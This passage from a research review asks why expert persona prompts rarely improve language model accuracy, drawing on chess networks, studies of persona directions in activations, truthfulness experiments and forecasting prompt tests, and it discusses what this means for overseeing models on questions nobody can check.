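The same vector therefore had very little effect in one setting and a large effect in the other. Whether asking for more skill helps depends on what sort of writer the model has already inferred. Most persona benchmarks consist of exam questions, which are carefully written and may already suggest a competent writer.

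### Telling a model the rating

Some chess models take the player's rating as an input, which is closer to a persona prompt. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called Allie, trained on 91 million games sampled so that each rating band was about equally common. Each game begins with two vectors, one for each player's rating. Allie learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3,000, and blends them for ratings in between.

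Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie, along with an older model, play 7,483 games against people on Lichess. When Allie received its opponent's rating as its own, it was roughly an even match for players below 2,100. Higher up it fell behind:

| Version of Allie | Strength against players rated 2,500 |
|---|---|
| Given a rating of 2,500, samples its moves | 2,136 |
| Given a rating of 2,500, always plays its most probable move | 2,260 |
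| Adds a fixed amount of search | 2,318 |
| Adds more search where a person would think longer | 2,528 |

Search means trying out continuations before choosing a move. Allie's search simulated about 50 continuations per move, using its own predictions of which moves people would play and who would win, so it added no outside chess knowledge. Search still added almost 270 points to the best result from a stated rating alone. This is probably because strong players calculate before they move, and the game record contains the move but not the calculation. Stating a rating of 2,500 changes which players Allie imitates but gives it no extra steps in which to calculate.

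For a language model, this would be called an elicitation gap, though it is hard to interpret. Allie had learned enough to play at a rating of 2,528, but only with extra computation, and changing the rating it was told to imitate would not provide that computation.

A request for skill can also fail because the model never learned what the words mean. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess network to follow written descriptions of a playing style. Language models wrote the descriptions from the moves and a list of measured features. Asking the network for strong or weak play did not change its strength. Even "play like an 800 rated player" left its rating within the margin of error of its usual 1,794, because all the training games were by fairly strong players, so no description was ever paired with weak play. Prompts that described particular bad habits did weaken its play. For example,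 "Move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat" lowered its rating to 1,605.

Testing this network only with "play well" and "play badly" would have suggested that it could play at only one level. Tests of language models could mislead in the same way, although toddler personas make them perform worse, which shows that at least some descriptions of ability affect them.

Badanin also tested the chess equivalent of a famous-expert persona, a prompt to play like a particular top player. With that prompt, the network's first choice matched the player's actual move 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.0% with another top player's name and 54.7% with no prompt. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the names had a small effect. Further training on the games of 14 individual top players, without any text, produced networks rated between 1,850 and 1,910, compared with 1,890 for the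 network they all started from. Each imitated its player more closely than the starting network did, but none was clearly stronger.

Requests outside the range of the training data are another problem. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) added text prompts to a strong chess network without changing the network's weights. As the rating in the prompt rose, the probabilities of different moves shifted fairly smoothly. But for ratings far below any in the training games, play drifted back towards stronger moves. Siu and Istead think this happens because the strong network underneath has more influence where training examples run out. The prompted model could interpolate between ratings it had seen, but it didn't extend the trend below them, so it isn't safe to assume that a model would extend it above them.

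### What a stated rating changes inside the network

With a rating input, researchers can change the requested skill without changing the position or any of the model's weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) does this with Maia-3, a model of human play from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The largest version of Maia-3 correctly predicts a person's move 57.1% of the time. Litman used a smaller version with eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which move information between squares of the board.

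Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how far the network's score for a given move changed. Averaging the layer numbers, with each head weighted by its effect, gives the depth at which the work behind that move is done:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect of head) / Σ (effect of head)

The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. The stated rating was raised from 700 to 2,500 in steps of 100, and the average depth increased at every step. The total increase was 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece. One early head contributed about the same at every rating. Two later heads became four to eight times more influential, and by 2,500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks.

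So the network leaves some of its later computation largely unused at low stated ratings and uses it at higher ones. This shift doesn't measure playing strength, however, because outright blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper as the rating rose, even though the network became less likely to play them. For knight forks, more than half of the shift came between ratings of 700 and 1,100, and less than a tenth between 2,100 and 2,500.

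In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model has less knowledge available when it imitates a weak player. They used Maia-2, an earlier model, and chose positions where it blundered at low stated ratings but found the best move at high ones. They used probes to detect 172 chess concepts in its activations, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings, so the activations contained information about the threat whether or not the model's move dealt with it.

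Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves. At stated ratings below 1,200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating did almost as well on activations from the lowest, at 80.0%. So most of the information needed to choose the better move was already in the activations when the model was imitating a novice, rather than being added by retraining on correct moves.

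These results explain how a model can play worse without losing knowledge, but they reveal little about how it could play better, because the test used only positions that the model already got right at its highest rating. In the top band that Jiao and colleagues report, retraining raised the share of best moves only from 89.4% to 91.2%.

### Outplaying every player in the data

A model can also play better than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind Allie, trained 50-million-parameter networks on Lichess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, although a more detailed analysis puts the first nearer 1,450. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

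The gains appeared only at low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would, and near 0 it almost always plays its most probable move.

If every player counts equally, the weighted sum over possible writers is the average of what the players would do. Moves drawn from this average are only as good as the average player's, so they can't beat the best player. Taking the most probable move instead amounts to a vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. Each mistake gets 10% of the vote, so a network that plays the most probable move is right every time, although most of the players it learned from are wrong.

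In games played by the network limited to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often lose because of an occasional blunder, which a vote can remove.

A vote can't remove a mistake that is more common than the best move. If 45% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the network makes the mistake. Zhang and colleagues think this kind of limit explains the third network's result, because players rated up to 1,500 vary less in their moves than groups with a lower cap. They found less variety, but could measure it only in positions that recur many times. Alternatively, a network of this size, learning from text alone, may be unable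 to play much above 1,500 whatever its data. All three results would fit that explanation. So would the result for Karvonen's larger network, which has the same number of parameters as these three and learned from better players without becoming much stronger, as far as ratings from different scales can be compared.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the voting idea with simulated experts whose errors they could control. They invented a large set of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom had a random 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

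Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model could surpass every source it learned from. If people write mostly about what they know, the most common answer on each subject comes from those who understand it, even when everyone else shares a misconception. A model may also combine facts that no single person knew together. For example, one writer might say where a company is based, and another might say who governs that city. Voting does neither of these things. Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

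This suggests that an expert persona may add little when a model already outplays the people it imitates. The network limited to players rated 1,000 could not have improved by imitating the best of them more closely, because voting already made it several hundred rating points stronger than any of them.

### Where language differs

Chess skill can be measured with a single rating based on results. Karvonen could separate strong games from weak ones because every game came with a rating, and one direction in the network's activations captured much of the difference. Expertise in language has no such scale, since a good physicist may be a poor lawyer. The word "expert" is also a much less reliable sign of accuracy than a rating of 2,500 is of strong play. This may partly explain the null results, as it did for the prompts that Badanin's network had no way to interpret.

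These chess models also lacked the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Badanin's came closest, but its later training taught it to follow descriptions of style. Karvonen's network had no default character and had to infer the player from the moves so far, so a strange opening could make it play much worse. Developers train assistants to answer accurately even when the question is badly written, which may already provide much of the benefit that the skill vector gave after 20 random moves. A gain as large as the one from 16.7% to 43.2% is therefore more likely in a base model continuing a careless forum post than in an assistant answering an exam question.

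## Explanation one: the default answer already comes from the best judge the model can play

The chess network gained most from its skill vector when a strange opening had led it to expect weak play. Post-training may already have given AI assistants that kind of gain, since it rewards accurate answers. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the view that Marks and colleagues set out, describes post-training as favouring a knowledgeable Assistant. If the Assistant already answers as well as any expert the model can imitate, a user who writes "You are an expert" is asking for a change that training has already made.

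### How training could use up the gain

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that question. An expert is more likely than a layperson to answer a hard question correctly, so training on such answers should make the Assistant more like an expert.

A toy calculation shows how this could produce the pattern in the persona experiments. Suppose a model can play only two characters: an expert who gets 90% of questions right and a layperson who gets 60% right. It starts with a weight of 10% on the expert. The expert is 1.5 times as likely as the layperson to give a correct answer, so each correct answer that training rewards multiplies the odds on the expert by 1.5. After n of them,

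odds on the expert = (1/9) × 1.5^n

accuracy = 0.60 + 0.30 × weight on the expert

Suppose also that an expert label multiplies the odds by 10, which is modest because many people who call themselves experts are not. A layperson label divides the odds by 10,000, because few experts claim to know nothing. The model's accuracy, in percent, is then:

| Correct answers rewarded | No label | Expert label | Layperson label |
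|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 61.1 |

Before training, the expert label raises accuracy by almost 13 points and the layperson label lowers it by 3. After 20 rewarded answers, the expert label raises accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, while the layperson label lowers it by almost 29. Accuracy never passes 90%, because the model can't play a better character.

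Post-training is more complicated than a choice between two characters, and it may also teach new skills. But the calculation shows that the ceiling explanation requires a default character very close to the most accurate one available.

### Where the default sits among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the default character lies among other characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, jester and oracle. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.

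Lu and colleagues then averaged the model's internal activations over the answers that played a role, keeping full and partial performances separate. Each average is a role vector. They computed a similar average for the default character, from answers given with no instruction or with one such as "Respond as yourself". Finally, they looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most.

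The main direction runs from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and it ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default character was only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, it was at least 27% from either end. "Generalist" was among the roles most similar to the default in every model.

This is roughly what the ceiling explanation predicts. Evaluators and analysts make careful judgments for a living, so a model that already resembles them should change little when a prompt asks for an expert.

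However, the distance measures differences in character, which may have little to do with accuracy. Lu and colleagues chose questions to bring out differences in personality, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" These questions have no answer key, so a consultant who is usually wrong could have much the same role vector as one who is usually right.

The role directions also leave out most of the variation in the models' activations, accounting for only 19% to 34% of it on ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest concerns the content and syntax of the response. The rest probably includes whatever a model has worked out about a physics problem.

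The main direction also isn't obviously a scale of expertise, since bards and consultants differ in much besides knowledge. Gemma's second direction looks more like one, with the amateur at one end and the theorist and synthesizer at the other. The default character was not at the expert end.

### What the base model already had

The ceiling explanation also has to account for where the expert comes from. If post-training selects that character, the base model should already be able to represent it. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same structure as in the post-trained model. The two models' first three directions had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means identical, and their vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99.

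But in this test the post-trained model wrote the answers, and Lu and colleagues recorded the base model's activations as it processed them. A bard's reply differs greatly from a consultant's, and any model that predicts text well would represent the difference. So the result doesn't show that the base model could play the roles on request, or that an unprompted base model writes like a consultant.

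In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the direction that separates the default character from the other roles in post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They then had the base models continue openings such as "My job is to". The continuations more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often described people with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", words like "friendly" and "helpful" became more common.

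*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy form early in a base model's training, and that directions taken from a base model still change the behaviour of its post-trained versions. Together, these results make it likely that post-training builds the Assistant largely out of characters the base model had already learned. But the results concern kindness, malice and flattery, so they don't show that post-training picks the character who is most often right.

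### Do models take personas up?

Low-knowledge personas harm performance, which seems to rule out the possibility that expert personas fail because the model ignores them. A model that acts on "toddler" presumably acts on "physicist" too. On this argument, the physicist persona doesn't help because it adds no knowledge that the default character lacks.

The argument assumes that playing up is like playing down. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested both on 100 school-level word problems, running each three times. They told seven models to answer as a middle-school student who was either weak or strong at mathematics. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

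| Model | No persona | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 97.7 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues infer from the last column that strong performance is already the models' default, which is the ceiling explanation. The three models with the most room to improve gained 2 to 3 points when prompted to act as strong students, but with 100 questions, gains that small could be chance. The strong-student prompt also asked for detailed explanations, while the prompt without a persona did not, so the gains could come from better working rather than the persona.

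The weak-student column is poor evidence that models take on a character's knowledge. The prompt listed typical difficulties and told the model to make realistic mistakes. A model can follow those instructions while still working out the right answer, much as an adult can fail a spelling test on purpose. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues asked Claude to check whether its answer suited the persona and revise it, its accuracy fell from 74% to 27%, though it could presumably still do the arithmetic.

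OpenAI's o1 shows that a model can adopt a persona's manner without its level of skill. When playing a weak student, o1 still got 99% of the answers right, often making the requested mistake and then correcting it. Yet a language model rated the contrast in reasoning style between its weak and strong performances at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. Many expert personas are only one sentence long, and Senthil Kumar and colleagues also found in early trials that one-sentence descriptions of an above-average or below-average student produced identical outputs, so they wrote long ones.

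Base models don't fully adopt low-knowledge personas either. They reproduce many typical human errors but usually make them less often than people do, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*.

Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence that models take up expert roles only in part. They tested 50 roles near the default end of their main direction, including lawyer, researcher and debugger, and the models usually adopted these roles while still describing themselves as AI systems. When they asked Qwen, playing an economist, where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the default character, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. An economist's birthplace doesn't affect the quality of the economics, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the fully immersed economist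 gave better answers.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar inside a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features that are easier to interpret, to compare the default Assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. In a middle layer, the personas shared 44 of the selected features with the Assistant, while the stories shared only 7. Features that make the model behave like the Assistant remained active in the personas and were absent from the stories.

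An assigned persona may therefore still be the Assistant, speaking in a different style, though Danilov and colleagues studied only a small model in emotional conversations. That would weaken the case that the default is already the best the model can do. If "physicist" mostly gives the Assistant a physicist's vocabulary, its score will match the default whether or not the model could play a better physicist.

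### Gains and losses that a ceiling doesn't predict

Taken strictly, the ceiling explanation implies that an expert label changes nothing. Yet Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that tailored expert personas helped one large model on over a third of their tasks. The explanation could still be right, because those labels also indicated what the question was about. The default character might also be as good as the model can manage on some subjects but not on others.

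The losses are harder to explain this way, because someone who is already an expert shouldn't get worse when reminded of it. Yet Hu and colleagues found that matched expert personas lowered accuracy in each of five models. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes falls short, but with a mathematics expert persona it counted nine.

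The most likely cause is interference, meaning the added instruction disrupts the answer regardless of what it asks for. *More Than Just Style* (2026) supports this by showing that personality instructions unrelated to skill lowered accuracy on easy science questions in all six conditions tested. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.6% with one personality and 76.6% with another. Training the same personalities into the model instead of prompting for them lowered accuracy by less than a point on the same questions. The prompt therefore seems to do more damage than the personality, unless the trained model expressed the personality more weakly.

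Interference makes a null result harder to interpret, because an expert persona that gains 3 points from skill and loses 3 points to disruption scores the same as one that does nothing. Comparing the expert with an irrelevant persona is fairer, since both disrupt the answer. In five of the models that Hu and colleagues tested, the matched expert ranged from 2.8 points below the average persona to 2.1 points above it, and the mean difference was about zero. This is better evidence for the ceiling explanation than the raw null results, although it comes from small models and fits partial uptake equally well.

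### A gain that should shrink through training

The toy calculation predicts that an expert label should help a base model, whose default is a mixture of writers, and that the gain should shrink as post-training proceeds. Testing this could show whether post-training creates the ceiling or the label never works at all. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, with the same label and the same questions at each stage of one model's training. Hu and colleagues' comparison with a "base model" is not such a test, because they use the term for the post-trained model without a persona.

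The closest early evidence is mixed. The careful-professor prompt that raised GPT-3's truthfulness worked on a base model, but it contained much besides the professor. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* describes a cleaner comparison, in which two sizes of GPT-3 translated French into English. The scores measure how closely each translation matched a human one:

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
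|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt from the original GPT-3 tests | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the phrases | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| A "masterful French translator" translates "flawlessly" | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt did much better than the standard prompt, but two plain language labels did nearly as well in the smaller model and slightly better in the larger one. Most of the gain therefore came from making the task clear. The remaining 3 points in the smaller model might come from the praise or from the different sentence around it.

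A label can also fail because the base model never learned what the label implies. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 1.6 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and one that saw each document's web address before the document for most of its training. They then tested both models on ten benchmarks, with and without a suitable web address, often an invented one, before the questions. Adding the address raised average accuracy from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary model and from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses.

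Both changes are small, but every question in that test followed five solved examples, and a run of correct answers already suggests a competent writer, just as rewarded answers do in the toy calculation. When Gao and colleagues removed the examples and tested only the model trained with addresses, the address of a real trivia site raised its accuracy on common-sense questions from 54.7% to 60.9%. The address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. So a label for a reliable source can improve a base model's answers when training has tied the label to reliable text. Training may not have done this for "world-class expert". If so, the phrase would do little for a base model, and the prediction would fail for reasons unrelated to a ceiling.

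Post-training evidently doesn't make models less responsive to personas as a rule, so that would be an unlikely reason for the gain to shrink, if it did. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models, each a base model and a trained version of it, on opinions, decisions and social judgments. After training, the average effect of changing one attribute of a persona, such as its tolerance for risk, was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its original size. However, none of these questions measured accuracy.

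A shrinking gain would indicate that post-training was now providing the benefit that the label once did, but it wouldn't show whether the training writers' knowledge set the limit that post-training reached. And a base model that showed no gain might have reached its ceiling without any post-training, like the chess networks that outplayed all their teachers.

### Asking the model directly

If the ceiling explanation is right, an overseer who asks what a wiser judge would say gains nothing over asking directly. Asking directly is also safer because it avoids interference and the unsupported detail that Ji and colleagues found in expert answers. Agreement between the default answer and a simulated expert's answer would not count as a second opinion, because both would come from the same character. A better judgment would require a better model, more time to reason or new information.

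A ceiling on exam questions may not extend to the questions overseers care about. In the toy calculation, every rewarded answer was correct. Suppose instead that the people grading the answers can't tell which are right, and that the expert and the layperson satisfy them equally often. The factor of 1.5 then becomes 1, training leaves the weights where they started, and an expert label is still worth almost 13 points. If the graders share the layperson's misconceptions, training moves the default away from the expert. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as fitting the Assistant's responses to the developers' preferences, and those preferences match the truth best where someone can check the answer. Post-training is therefore most likely to have used up the gain from a persona on exam questions, and least likely to have done so on work that nobody can check.

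## Explanation two: the model has no better judge than the people it learned from

Post-training can make the default character as good as the best one the model can play. According to the missing-knowledge explanation, that best character is about as good as the people whose text the model learned from. The model can then imitate the best of those people when given the label "world-class expert", but it has learned from nobody who fits the label "a judge wiser than any human".

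### Why a superhuman judge may be missing

Training text contains many passages in which experts answer difficult questions correctly. To predict those passages, a model has to learn what experts say, so the right prompt or a little fine-tuning can make it answer like an expert, even if the person asking could never have given the answer. But no training text comes from a judge who is reliably right where every human expert is wrong. Even the superhuman characters in novels say only what human authors wrote for them. The model has therefore never had to learn what such a judge would say.

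An expert who is right about everything human experts have settled and an oracle who is right about everything would give the same answers to settled questions, so no amount of text about those questions would let the model distinguish the two. They would differ only on open questions, where the oracle has left no text. A prompt could put all the weight on the oracle in the weighted sum over possible writers, but the model would still have to predict what the oracle would write, and training has never corrected that prediction. If the model answers an open question correctly, it must have worked the answer out, and it may not need the oracle for that.

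This makes some encouraging experiments on oversight harder to interpret. Researchers sometimes have non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, then check the result against the experts' answers. If the model gives answers that its supervisors could not have given, the supervision may only have led it to imitate the experts in its training text, even though weak supervisors appear to have overseen a stronger system. If so, the model would have nobody to imitate on questions that no expert can answer.

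The argument applies to mistakes that experts share. The chess networks outplayed everyone they learned from because a vote removes mistakes that different players make separately. However, a vote can't remove a mistake that most players make.

### How a model learns whom to believe

Even an ordinary reliable expert is hard to find in training text, because no writer is right about everything. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models solve this by grouping writers who share traits such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Writers who are right about medicine and writers who are right about history can then belong to one "truthful persona", although neither group knows the other's subject.

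They looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early assistant model, using the misleading questions of TruthfulQA. A probe that received only the model's activations on the question could predict whether the coming answer would be truthful, with up to about 70% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the model on one set of questions and graded its answers to unrelated ones. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

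| Fine-tuning | Other TruthfulQA questions | Separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2 | 45.3 |

A fact about blood types doesn't help with a question about the climate, so the gain from 31.7% to 58.0% probably comes from a change in which writers the model imitates. However, some of it may arise because the right answer in TruthfulQA is often "no". On the separate set of misconceptions, the gain of about 5 points is well within the margin of error of about 10 points. The fall after untruthful fine-tuning was large on both sets.

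Joshi and colleagues trained a small network to predict artificial arithmetic equations to find out what the training text must contain for this to work. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol might really mean addition, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, but some sources treat it as subtraction and write 1. Every equation carries the name of its source. Truthful sources use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20% of the time.

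In the main test, three sources wrote equations with all four operators, and four others used only three. The network had to predict what those four would write with the missing operator. In one version, two of the three complete sources were always truthful and the third was always untruthful. The network then gave true answers for a source that had been truthful with its three operators, and false answers for one that had been untruthful.

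In the other version, each of the three complete sources was truthful about two operators and wrong about the other two, with little overlap between them. Every true meaning still appeared somewhere in the training data, but no group of sources was reliable on all four operators. The network tended to give false answers even for the most truthful new source. It apparently matched that source to the complete source with the most similar record, which was wrong about the fourth operator.

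So the training text must contain the truth, and the people who write it must also resemble each other. Otherwise the model can't apply what it learned about their reliability to a new subject. A persona prompt has the same requirement, since it can only point to a group of writers that the model has learned to recognise.

Probes on the network from the first version also recovered the true answer with at least 92% accuracy, whether or not the named source was truthful. They recovered the false answer with 79% to 96% accuracy, and did much worse on the answer to an unrelated operation. The network therefore seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the source, so it may be possible to recover the truth from a model that is imitating someone unreliable. But the training data included both meanings of every operator, and Joshi and colleagues say that, if their hypothesis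 is right, models could not generalise to contexts where they had seen no true statements.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few suspected the bacterium that causes many of them. A model trained only on medical text from that period would have learned to recognise careful, well-informed writers, and when prompted to answer as the best gastroenterologist, it would have repeated their mistake.

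The artificial world is simpler than real text, which could make it easier or harder for a model to favor the truth there. Its sources have names, whereas a language model usually has to infer who is writing. Its true and false answers are also equally easy to compute. If the truth is often simpler or fits better with everything else a real model has learned, the model might tend to produce it even without a group of truthful writers.

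### Abilities that no writer supplied

The main reply to the missing-persona argument is that models no longer learn only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This can work even if no one has ever written a correct answer, as long as the checker can recognise one.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).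 Nobody who wrote the training text had a proof, so the model can't have found it by imitating someone who did. It may have combined methods that different mathematicians had published, but with Alpöge's guidance it still got further than any of them. The strict form of the missing-knowledge explanation, that a model never knows more than its training writers, is therefore false.

Developers normally apply reinforcement learning to the Assistant, so a new ability should appear in the default answer. On problems whose answers can be checked, the ceiling explanation therefore replaces the missing-knowledge explanation.

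Does this extend to judgments that nobody can check? A rough calculation suggests why it might not. Suppose a model succeeds on a type of hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and developers collect 64,000 attempts. About 64 are correct. A perfect checker rewards those and nothing else. Now suppose the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong attempts. It will reward about 640 of those, so only one rewarded attempt in eleven is correct. In general, if the checker accepts every correct attempt,

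share of rewarded attempts that are correct = s / (s + f × (1 − s))

where s is the model's success rate and f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If the model already succeeds half the time, the same checker rewards correct attempts 99% of the time. A slightly unreliable human grader can therefore do a good job of training a model on questions it mostly gets right, and a terrible job on the rare insights that would take it beyond its teachers. The calculation treats the wrong attempts as unrelated to each other. If they share a flaw that graders like, training will find and reinforce it.

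To solve checkable problems, a model has to learn to test its own steps, consider alternatives and abandon a line of thought that isn't working. These habits are useful in any subject, so there is some hope that a model could learn them from mathematics and then use them to judge a research plan, where no checker is available.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared and 17 had weakened. The effects that disappeared were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, while those that remained mostly concerned preferences and judgment. The tendency of model judges to favour their own output grew stronger.

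One would expect that pattern if training improves whatever it can check, but the numbers behind it are small. Of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or grew stronger, compared with eight of the other 40. Most of the known faults of model judges faded, as did most of the other findings. So judgment seems to improve with newer models, though perhaps more slowly than skills that can be checked against an answer key.

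### Forecasting, where the answer arrives later

Forecasting lies between mathematics and pure judgment because its answers can be checked, but only after the fact. A prediction about whether an event will happen by December can't be checked when it is made, but it can be by January. Superforecasters have records of unusually accurate predictions, so "You are a superforecaster" names a type of person whose reliability has been measured.

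Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 37 changes to a plain request for a probability. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

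where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

Most of the prompts told the model how to think, for example by starting from how often similar events have happened. Only one gave it an expert identity: "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." A second study added a longer superforecaster persona, 17 other prompts and two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. These are the results that matter most here, from the main analysis that Schoenegger and colleagues had planned in advance:

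| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Short superforecaster persona | −0.001 |
| Long superforecaster persona | −0.002 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Apply Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, then choose | +0.033 |
| Procedure written by superforecasters | +0.023 |

After correction for the number of prompts tested, no prompt was significantly better than the plain request, and the last three in the table were significantly worse. Three prompts in the first study, none of them personas, did beat the plain request in a simpler analysis that ignored the repetition of questions. These were instructions to consider base rates, to imagine 100 similar cases, or to state a general principle first.

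The short persona made the model sound more confident, but its forecasts were about as accurate as before. On average they were 17.1 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request. Expert personas have a similar effect on open-ended tasks, where they produce longer, more detailed answers.

The test could have missed a modest benefit. Judging by the reported statistics, the persona's effect has a standard error of roughly 0.005, so the result is compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.012. That would have been a meaningful gain, since the models beat the constant 50% forecaster by only about 0.035.

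The null result also doesn't show that the models had no superforecaster to imitate. Superforecasters have explained their methods at length, and some of the prompts spelled those methods out. But the models lacked recent news, because their training data ended between October 2023 and July 2024 and the prompts supplied no articles. A real superforecaster who had read no news for five months or more would struggle too. On some questions, skill could make little difference for anyone, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than it had been a week earlier.

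In this case, the model lacked information that no character could have had, so the information has to come from something like a search tool rather than a different label. In forecasting, developers can also train a model beyond imitation by rewarding it for being right once the outcomes are known. Schoenegger and colleagues expect larger gains from methods like these than from prompts. The models they tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems forecast.

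### Research judgment, where the answer may never arrive

A choice between research proposals is harder to check than a forecast. If a proposal is rejected, nobody finds out what it would have produced, and the success of the project chosen instead doesn't show that the choice was right. Overseers of AI would also like to hand this judgment to AI systems, since they may need those systems to do much of the research on making AI safe.

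*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

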